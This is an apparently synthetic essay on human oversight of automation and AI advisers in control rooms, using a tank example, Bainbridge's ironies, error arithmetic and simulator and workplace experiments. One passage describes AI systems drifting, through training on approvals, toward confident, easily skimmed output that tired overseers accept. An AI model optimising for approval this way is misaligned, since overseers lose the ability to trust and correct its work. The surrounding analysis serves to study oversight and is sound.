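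Bad sensor data affects a learned controller much as it affects the PID loop, which kept filling the tank while its level sensor was stuck at 55. Good control can also hide a fault that the sensors measure correctly, as *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out. If a leak in the tank grows over a week, the PID loop opens the inlet valve a little further each day and holds the level at 60. The level starts to fall only after the valve reaches its limit, which happens when the leak equals the production unit's entire normal draw. An operator working the valve by hand would have wondered on the second day why it had to be open so far. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automatic system to monitor for unusual movement in the things it adjusts, and to fail obviously.

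Mode confusion arises when people lose track of who or what is in control. At 14:00 the operator puts the half-open valve in manual for a fitter and forgets to switch it back. At 14:15 the AI writes a set point of 75, and the screen shows 75, but the loop no longer moves the valve. When the batch starts, the tank loses 1.5 per cent a minute and is empty by 15:40. Neither the manual setting nor the AI's set point was wrong on its own. Bainbridge compares this to a human team in which nobody has made clear who is responsible for what.

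### Bainbridge's ironies

Loss of skill takes longest to appear, and it is central to Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", which researchers still draw on in their arguments. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can specify. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not automate, plus monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. It also requires a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but someone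 called to a failing process does not have that time. Since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual, yet automation has left them with less. Her main irony is therefore that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, a person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

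Her criticism also covers advice, which people who cite the paper against automation tend to leave out. An operator following advice reacts more slowly and less smoothly than one who worked out the actions, and gets no practice in thinking. She mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. She adds that if an operator merely carries out the computer's instructions, the computer might as well send them to a more reliable device. The same argument applies to an operator whose job is to press "accept".

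The argument applies only when a person has to take over, and Bainbridge accepts that this isn't always necessary. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut down automatically. Where a failure develops within seconds, she says the automatic response must be reliable, and if it can't be and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process shouldn't be built. The irony applies to an aircraft in flight but largely not to the tank, whose interlock can close a valve without anyone's skill. Loss of skill also depends partly on management's choices. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, and thinks the most successful automation may need the greatest spending on training. Even in 1983, she saw concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand,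 almost all of whom have now retired.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend the argument by questioning an assumption they say Bainbridge did not explicitly address, that a machine can replace a person and leave everything else unchanged. They also object to treating variation between people as a defect, because work never quite matches what its designers imagined and people make the system function by adapting. On that view, "differences between shifts" should not be listed as an error until the reasons for them are known. The night crew may run the tank at 65 because they have learned that the valve sticks in the cold, and a controller set to 60 around the clock would remove that precaution. The paper gives good reason to ask why shifts differ, but it doesn't establish that the differences usually help, because it describes cases, such as operating-theatre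 staff who had to rearrange a new monitoring display before every procedure, and gives no counts.

Other critics doubt that the predicted pattern, known as the lumberjack effect, appears in realistic work at all. The effect is that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with expert operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues dispute that test in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The next section covers their disagreement.

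### The ironies restated for AI

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thinks learned systems keep the old problems and add new ones. Her *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists five ironies: AI is still not very intelligent; the more adaptive it is, the less people understand it; the more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings; its limits and biases grow harder to see; and natural conversation makes its trustworthiness harder to judge. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates offshore safety, has passed the list on to its industry in *Five AI paradoxes*.

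The claim about intelligence describes the systems of 2023 and has dated badly. The other four claims do not depend on it, and three of them become more serious as AI improves. In the tank example, a PID rule behaves the same way in March as in January, but a learned adviser that the supplier has retrained in between may recommend 70 where it used to recommend 75, and the operator's sense of when to trust it is then out of date. Operators also cannot easily tell when to pay closer attention. Endsley cites her own analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of their situation awareness were very weakly related to how much they actually knew.

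Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another stop paying close attention, and because they leave the work to the agent, they lose the skills they need to judge it. The paper also describes a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the system can drift towards confident, easily skimmed output that tired people approve. A supplier that retrained the tank's adviser on accepted set points would run this risk.

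Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page to evaluate while an agent asks for permission to act. They also reject the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and people seldom study them in detail. Both replies are reasonable. However, much of their evidence about AI comes from programmers, chatbot users and people writing essays, so it supports a mechanism that is plausible in control rooms but that they have not measured there.

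### When a human check reduces errors

Simple arithmetic shows when it helps to have a person approve an AI's decisions. Suppose the AI makes N decisions and is wrong in a share e of them. The person catches a share c of the wrong ones and puts them right. The person also rejects a share r of the right ones, and a share h of those rejections does harm. Then

errors without a check = N × e

errors with a check = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r × h].

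The check reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × r × h.

The left side is the share of decisions that the person corrects, and the right side is the share that the person changes from right to wrong. The figures below are invented and use N = 10,000 and h = 50%.

| Case | e | c | r | Errors without a check | Errors with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 60% | 0.5% | 200 | about 105 |
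| More wrongful rejections | 2% | 60% | 3% | 200 | 227 |
| More accurate AI | 0.2% | 60% | 0.5% | 20 | about 33 |
| Sensor fault that also misleads the person | 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 200 | about 165 |

In the starting case, the person catches 120 of the 200 wrong recommendations and lets 80 through. They also reject 49 of the 9,800 right ones, and about 25 of those rejections do harm, for a total of about 105 errors. If they reject 3% of the right recommendations (r = 3%), harmful rejections rise to 147, more than the 120 wrong recommendations they catch.

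With the more accurate AI, the operator is exactly as good as before but has only 20 wrong recommendations to catch, and still almost 10,000 right ones that they could reject by mistake. For the check to prevent at least as many errors as it causes, the operator may wrongly reject no more than about one right recommendation in 400, compared with about one in 41 for the less accurate AI. If Bainbridge is right that watching reliable automation also makes people less alert, and c falls to 20 per cent as a result, errors rise further, to 41.

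Mitchell and colleagues reject the claim that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. The arithmetic supports only the narrower claim that having people approve every action can become harmful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people watch the system's overall behaviour and retrain or redesign it. A plant could stop approving each set point and still have an engineer review the tank's record every week.

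*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives an older, related rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the misses and false alarms of each, how often failures occur, and the costs and benefits of the decisions. The human-check model leaves out costs, which can change the conclusion. If a wrong recommendation that gets through costs ten times as much as a harmful rejection, the check at r = 3% prevents 120 errors and adds 147 that each cost a tenth as much. Most managers would accept that even though the total number of errors rises. The model also ignores delay, so an approval at 15:10 counts as a success. And it compares the checked AI only with the AI alone. If the operator working unaided would have made 90 errors, the 105 in the starting case are 15 more than without the AI.

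Telling operators to be more suspicious may not help, because c and r tend to rise together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. An operator who rejects more readily might catch 80 per cent of wrong advice instead of 60, but if r also rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent, errors rise from 105 to 187. Showing the valve's trend beside the recommendation is more promising, since it could raise c without raising r.

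A plant that wanted to use the inequality would have to measure c, which is difficult when an accurate AI makes few mistakes. An AI that makes one recommendation every five minutes takes about 35 days to make 10,000, and at e = 0.2% only 20 of them are wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software testing, proposes planting known faults and recording how many the reviewer catches. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. In the model's terms, planted faults may raise r as well as c. A planted recommendation must also never reach the valve, so it is safer to try this method in a simulator than on a plant.

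### Faults that mislead both the machine and the person

The model uses a single value of c, but operators catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. When the level sensor sticks, the AI and the operator rely on the same wrong reading, and even a careful operator will seldom catch the error. If half of the AI's wrong recommendations come from faults like this, and the operator still catches 60 per cent of the others, c falls to 30 per cent. The last row of the table shows this case, with 165 errors instead of 105.

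Common-cause failures like this one also weaken direct control, because the controller and the person on the loop receive the same wrong reading. A later section covers accidents in which instruments misled people this way.

Adding a second sensor helps less when the same cause can make both fail. If each fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as the same wrong calibration, both fail together about one time in 1,000. A third sensor with the same calibration would hardly improve on that, but a different kind of instrument would. This is why a gauge on the side of the tank remains useful long after control room operators stop needing it for routine work. Bainbridge mentions a proposal with the same purpose, to wire the displays of the main process measurements directly and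 use software displays only for the detail.

A person's judgment can also depend on the AI's when the instruments are working properly. Endsley writes that people anchor on a recommendation and then tend to find evidence that confirms it. An operator who sees "75" first may find reasons for 75. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. That should make the two opinions more independent, but the advice no longer saves any work because the operator has to do the whole task each time. This makes sense for a few consequential decisions a day, but not for 288.

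### Rare faults and false alarms

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose a program checks every hour whether the tank's valve has jammed. The valve jams once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. The program detects 99 per cent of jams and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours without a jam.

Suppose an alarm system monitors a machine for 100,000 hours, in which there are 100 jams. It detects 99 of them and gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 hours without a jam, a rate of 1 per cent an hour. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 9 per cent. Detecting every jam would barely change this, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent an hour would make about half of the alarms real. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most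 warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

If the program only advises, operators may dismiss a real jam along with the false alarms. If it closes the inlet by itself, it interrupts the supply unnecessarily about ten times for each jam it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful an interruption is compared with an overflow.

The same arithmetic affects how managers should read a log of overrides. In the model's starting case, operators reject 120 wrong recommendations and 49 right ones, so 71 per cent of their overrides are correct. With the more accurate AI, they reject 12 wrong ones and about 50 right ones, so only 19 per cent are correct. The operators are exactly as good as before, and the share falls because the AI makes fewer mistakes for them to catch, but a manager might conclude from the log that they had become careless.

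## Simulator experiments: control-room tasks with more and less automation

Simulators let researchers study automation failures that they can't deliberately cause in a working plant. Researchers can choose when the automation stops or gives a wrong answer, and compare how people with different amounts of automation handle the same failure. Much of this work tests the lumberjack effect, the disputed claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after the automation fails.

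### Eighteen experiments combined

Wickens and colleagues base their defence of the lumberjack effect on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In each experiment, people did a task, such as process control or flying, with at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured success in different units, the meta-analysis compares rankings using a statistic called Kendall's tau.

An experiment on the tank might compare four arrangements: no help, a forecast, a recommended set point, and a controller that acts alone. If the more automated arrangement holds the level better in five of the six possible pairs and worse in one, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1, when more automation is worse in every pair, to 1, when it is better in every pair. The meta-analysis counted statistically insignificant differences as ties.

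| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

If there were no ties, 0.51 would mean that people did better with more automation in about three pairs out of four. Likewise, −0.34 would mean that they did worse with more automation in about two pairs out of three once it failed and they had to work by hand.

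The evidence is better for the benefit than for the harm. Of the nine experiments that tested return-to-manual performance, five found that people did worse after more automation, three found practically no relation, and one found that they did better. For situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Tau ignores the size of an effect, so a two-second delay counts as much as a wrecked plant if both differences are significant. But small experiments often miss real effects, and the meta-analysis would have counted any harm they missed as a tie.

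The meta-analysis also examined where the harm begins. Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, far worse than in the full set. A plausible reason is that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the process, and this thinking helps them when the automation fails.

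For the tank, this boundary lies between a forecast that the level will reach zero at 4:50 and a message to raise the set point to 75. Both are augmentation, so the boundary between advising and acting comes later. If the finding is right, a company cannot avoid the harm just by keeping a human in the loop, because the harm starts when the machine gives the operator instructions.

However, little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The details of one of them indicate a different boundary.

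### A life-support plant with one wrong diagnosis

In that experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support plant for a space capsule. The plant normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. When a part failed, such as when a valve stuck open, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair.

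The students were split into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and each of the others had a different one. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions for the student to carry out, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student approved them. All three count as augmentation because the student carried out or approved every action. The day after a training session, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aids were available only in the middle three blocks.

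Students with any of the aids diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those without one. The aids gave their first wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block.

| Aid | Average time to identify a fault | Average time with oxygen out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
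| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Carries out actions once approved | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so students with the most automated aid had no better information than the others. They were quicker because they accepted the diagnosis sooner. For the hardest faults, students had to try something and watch how the plant reacted, and those with the most automated aid tended to skip that test.

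In the last block, the students worked without the aids. Those who had been carrying out the actions themselves controlled the oxygen better than they had in the first block, as one would expect after several hours of practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions for them controlled it slightly worse than they had in the first block. The effect was weak, and no group became worse at diagnosis.

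The students who received a list of actions improved as much as those who received only a diagnosis, and the harm appeared when the machine began to carry the actions out. This result fits badly with a boundary between analysing information and selecting actions. A boundary between advising and acting fits better, although the students still approved every action the machine carried out. An operator who presses "accept" and lets the software write 75 into the controller is in much the same position.

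The wrong diagnosis did more harm. Manzey's team had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 1 of the 14 without one (7 per cent) got the same fault wrong.

Automation bias did not measurably depend on the degree of automation. The differences between 5, 6 and 7 students out of 14 are well within chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. If the true rates for two aids were 30 and 50 per cent, an experiment with 14 people per group would detect the difference only about one time in five. A reliable test would need roughly 90 per group. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment with airline pilots in which wrong advice about ice on the aircraft did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the ice.

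Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

A follow-up experiment gave 88 students the most automated aid. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start. The students who saw the early failure gradually regained their trust in the aid, but they kept checking it more thoroughly than the others. This is a good argument for including wrong recommendations in simulator training for plant operators.

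The last section's arithmetic used an invented value of 60 per cent for c, the share of wrong recommendations that a person catches. In these experiments, c was 57 per cent for the first group of students, 80 per cent for those in the follow-up who had never seen the aid fail, and 95 per cent for those who had. In two earlier experiments with similar tasks, it was 79 and 25 per cent. This range is too wide for a plant to take its own value of c from the literature.

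None of the three aids in this experiment acted without approval. An earlier experiment with a version of the same simulator compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with the veto spent longer checking the diagnoses and coped better when the automation later broke down. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite. However, the aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, and having that time to check may have helped people more than the veto itself. The tank's 14:15 notice with a "cancel" button would offer the same benefit only to an operator who was at the screen.

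### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professional plant operators, so they studied licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews carried out procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

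Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the computer support itself goes wrong. In the experiment, a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system did not close, but the computer support went on working. On the tank, this would be like the inlet valve jamming while the AI adviser still gives good advice. Nobody would expect a more capable adviser to make things worse in that case.

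The objection is sound, but the result for plant faults is still useful. Crews with more automated support handled a fault in the plant no worse than crews with less, which matters because a plant may well have more faults in its valves than in its advisory software.

Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measurements. The test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings too little weight.

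Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, answer some of these criticisms. The slides cover four nuclear simulator studies, one of which appears to be the disputed experiment. According to the slides, the test of situation awareness did respond when the scenarios changed, and similar methods had detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory. These are fair replies about the measurements, but they do not address the main objection, that the computer support never failed.

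Another of the four studies, from 2009, is closer to direct control. Automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators watched and helped when something failed. The researchers expected the operators to lose track of the process and searched the recordings for moments when they had. They found 17 possible cases, but after closer analysis concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study was exploratory and varied several other things, including staffing and displays, so it is weak evidence that such a decline never happens.

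A study from 1998 raises a different difficulty. Experts had ranked six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the ranking by counting what the controllers, protections and automatic sequences did in each one. They could get almost any ranking, depending on the formula. A laboratory researcher can add one function to an aid and call the result more automated, but a control room has hundreds of automatic devices, so "more automation" may not have a definite meaning there. If it doesn't, the prediction that more automation makes failures worse has no definite meaning either.

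The same slides list six experiments with professional or military participants, including both nuclear experiments on automated procedures. Five of the six measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis included few experts and consider the question open. That seems right, although expertise is clearly not complete protection, since the wrong advice about icing misled commercial pilots. In a decisive experiment, licensed crews would rely on highly automated procedures for a long time, and the experimenters would then make the procedures go wrong.

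### Signallers and automatic routes

Railway signallers are better subjects for studying direct control, because many already supervise a system that acts by itself. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson used the railway's training simulator to study six signallers who had each worked at a large London signal box for at least five years.

Each signaller worked the same half-hour of the timetable in three ways. In the first, they set every route by hand. In the second, they could also fix a standard path, which trains then followed until the signaller cancelled it. In the third, the most automated, the system read the timetable, chose routes and settled conflicts between trains without the signaller's approval. In all three, an interlocking prevented both the signaller and the automation from setting conflicting routes. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a platform at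 a busy station.

The simulator's score for keeping to the timetable averaged 75 per cent when signallers worked by hand, 82 per cent with fixed paths and 85 per cent with full automation. Scores also varied least between signallers under full automation, which supports the claim that direct control removes differences between shifts. But most of the gain came from fixed paths, a much simpler technology, and two of the six signallers scored highest with them.

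On a nine-point scale, the signallers rated their workload under full automation at 1.8 before the platform closed and 3.7 afterwards. When they set routes by hand, it rose from 4.4 to 5.5. Their workload was lower with automation even during the disruption, but it increased more, probably because they had to become involved again in a task they had only been watching. Under full automation they had spent on average six minutes of each quarter-hour sitting back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand.

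The signallers also controlled the automation with electronic reminders, which they can place on signals to keep trains off a piece of track. They used these far more under full automation than in the other two arrangements, although the platform was closed in all three. Balfe and colleagues explain that signallers commonly use reminders to stop the system from choosing a route they do not want. This removes options in advance, so signallers don't have to reject the system's decisions one by one. An operator would be doing the same by narrowing the range of set points open to the tank's AI while the valve is sticking.

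These results do not settle the dispute over the lumberjack effect. The automatic system never broke down, and the simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so nobody can tell how well the signallers handled the disruption itself. The experiment also did not measure situation awareness, and with only six participants, the averages could easily shift in a larger group. It does show that experienced people got better results on average from automation that acts by itself, in conditions close to their normal work.

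### AI advice in a formaldehyde plant

The experiments described so far used fairly traditional automation. A larger one tested an AI adviser in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group had unranked alarms and paper procedures, the second had alarms ranked by importance, the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same as the third plus the AI adviser. The analysis used data from 87 of the participants.

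The adviser combined a probability model, built from the physical equations of the process, with controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). It was not a language model. It detected a fault, warned of the likely consequences and listed a few steps suited to the situation, which the participant then carried out.

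Each participant faced three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the middle one, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling fault put the reactor at risk of overheating during an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes until a colleague outside could repair the fault.

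The fairest test of the AI compares the group that had it with the group that had everything except the AI. In the two easier scenarios, the AI group reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and had fewer alarms. In the middle scenario, their adjustments were also more accurate and the consequences for the plant were less serious. In the hardest scenario, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios, so the experiment does not show that the AI made people more likely to succeed.

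Amazu and colleagues conclude that ranked alarms with paper procedures worked best in the hardest scenario, ahead of the AI. They base this on a statistical model that estimates each group's chance of success, but a second model in the paper ranks the groups differently.

| Support in the hardest scenario | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
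| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same with AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The AI group comes third in one model and first in the other, so neither result deserves much confidence. Ranking the alarms significantly reduced failures in this scenario compared with leaving them unranked. That reduction also calls for some caution, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably be significant by chance.

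The errors researchers saw during the sessions may explain why the AI did not help more. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and that some skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to read a procedure in full.

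Other participants tried to follow both the AI and the procedures. The AI's steps were a shortened version of the procedures, so the two sometimes seemed to disagree, and participants who thought so stopped using the AI. Theory predicts such conflicts when a plant has more than one adviser, and here they arose even though both sources were designed for the same plant and goal. Better integration might fix this, for instance by marking the AI's steps within the full procedure.

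During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none managed to. Another participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Good advice does not prevent this kind of slip. Amazu and colleagues do not count most of these errors, so their observations don't show how often they occur.

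The AI's effect on situation awareness is unclear. Abbas and colleagues report, based on data from 47 participants, that the AI increased it. But people with the AI scored lower than those without it when questioned during the scenarios, and a questionnaire after each scenario showed no clear difference. People may feel they understand a situation because they can read an explanation on the screen, yet know less about the plant than someone who had to work out the cause.

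The experiment cannot say anything about automation bias, because the researchers staged faults in the plant and not in the adviser.

### Students, short sessions and staged failures

Students differ from operators in ways that could bias the results in either direction. An experienced operator may recognise a wrong diagnosis because it does not match how a particular valve usually fails. But the same operator may have stopped checking closely after seeing the software be right for three years. Most of the students also worked alone, whereas a control room often has a second person who can question a decision.

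The sessions were short. The students in the life-support experiment had used their aids for two hours when they had to return to manual control, while an operator might go a year without running a batch by hand. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the weak effects they found when people returned to manual control may understate the problem in real plants. Bainbridge's argument about fading skill concerns months and years, so experiments this short can't confirm or refute it.

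Failures also come much more often in experiments than in real operations. Students in the first life-support experiment saw 18 correct diagnoses before their one wrong one, whereas the more accurate AI in the last section's arithmetic would give about 500 right recommendations for each wrong one. In the follow-up experiment, seeing 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one made no significant difference, but that is little evidence of what happens after 500. People in an experiment also expect something to go wrong, because they assume that is why they were invited.

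Staged failures are also usually detectable. In the life-support plant, the readings always contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a careful student could find the error. With a common-cause failure such as the tank's stuck level sensor, the share of people who follow bad advice could be well above 43 per cent.

For these reasons, the comparisons between groups are more useful than the rates. We can reasonably expect operators to check more carefully after a recent failure, because students who differed only in that experience behaved differently in the same simulator. But the experiments don't justify expecting 43 per cent of operators, or 20 per cent, to follow the next wrong recommendation in a particular plant. Estimating that share requires studying people doing their own jobs with real products, as the workplace experiments in the next section do.

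## Workplace experiments: AI advice, explanations and overrides

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether people make better use of an AI's advice if they can see what the AI reacted to. In the summer of 2021, 56 employees of a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected pictures of circuit boards with help from an AI. Unlike the students in most simulator experiments, they knew these products and this kind of inspection from their jobs.

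### Circuit boards at Siemens

Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. Next to each board, the screen showed a picture of a faultless one and the AI's score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told the workers that a defect was more likely when the score was below 90 and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often.

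A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the board where the AI suspected a defect. The scores were the same for both groups. Six workers ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board, which left 48 workers and 9,600 judgements.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approves every board scores only 50 per cent. The last row of the table is calculated from the other published figures.

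| Result | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Correct AI judgements overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Errors per 200 boards | about 13 | about 3 | 5 |

The AI alone missed two defects and wrongly flagged three good boards as defective. Workers who saw only the score corrected more than four of these five mistakes on average, but they also changed nearly 13 correct judgements into wrong ones. Workers with the heatmap corrected almost all five mistakes and introduced about three new ones. By the human-check inequality, having a person check the AI made results worse than the AI alone in the first group and better in the second, though both groups used the same AI. Both groups took about five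 seconds per board.

The workers' main error was overriding correct AI warnings, rather than the automation bias that had been the worry in the life-support simulator. Workers who were given only a score missed about five of the 28 defects, and at least four of those five were on boards the AI had correctly flagged. They presumably looked at the boards, saw nothing wrong and approved them.

Workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone only on good boards, of which they rejected fewer than one on average, against the AI's three. They missed about two defects, as did the AI. They found nearly all the defects that the AI had missed but let through about two that it had caught. Their advantage is therefore smaller than it looks, because Senoner and colleagues consider a missed defect worse than a rejected good board.

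The 96.9 per cent figure also rests on only five AI mistakes, the same five for every worker, and could be quite different for five others. One board in seven was defective, far more than these workers normally see, and people who expect defects probably look harder. Senoner and colleagues reply that both groups saw the same boards, which supports the comparison between the groups but not the rates themselves. Nobody inspected the boards without AI, so the experiment can't show how much the AI helped.

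### Why the heatmap helped

Senoner and colleagues think the heatmap let experts compare the AI's judgement with their own knowledge. But when they repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. A simpler explanation that fits both results is that the heatmap showed people where to look, and a missing component is easy to see once someone looks there.

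If so, heatmaps should help less when looking at the right spot isn't enough to reach the right answer. A second experiment in the same paper suggests this. In it, 113 American radiologists assessed 50 chest X-rays with an AI score, again with or without a heatmap. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, and the radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct judgements. But they overruled only 50.8 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7 per cent without the heatmap. The heatmap seems to have made them more likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Senoner and colleagues call their results consistent across the two settings, which is true of overall accuracy but not of catching the AI's errors.

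Highlights can also mislead. An earlier experiment that Senoner and colleagues cite found a gain of only 1.5 percentage points, and its participants had seen some deliberately biased explanations. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, which simulates inspection in a chocolate factory, builds on research on visual cues suggesting that highlighting part of an image may have drawbacks as well as benefits. For example, an inspector may give the rest of the image less attention.

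### Buyers who overruled an algorithm

A board is either defective or not, so researchers can mark each override right or wrong. Most business decisions have no correct answer to check against, so to tell whether an override helped, researchers have to find out what would have happened without it.

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) tested human overrides of an algorithm at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales history to flag poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. The company's buyers could overrule it and keep a product, and did so more than half the time. For 12 months, the company followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic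 Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

This is close to a direct comparison of augmentation (the first set of stores) with automation (the second). Stores that followed the buyers' decisions were 5.77 per cent less profitable.

For products new to the market, though, the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent. The overall result was negative because the great majority of car parts are mature or in decline. The researchers think buyers had information about new parts that was not available to the algorithm. Car dealers handle repairs under warranty and buy parts straight from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts fail. Interviews confirmed that buyers often talk to the manufacturers.

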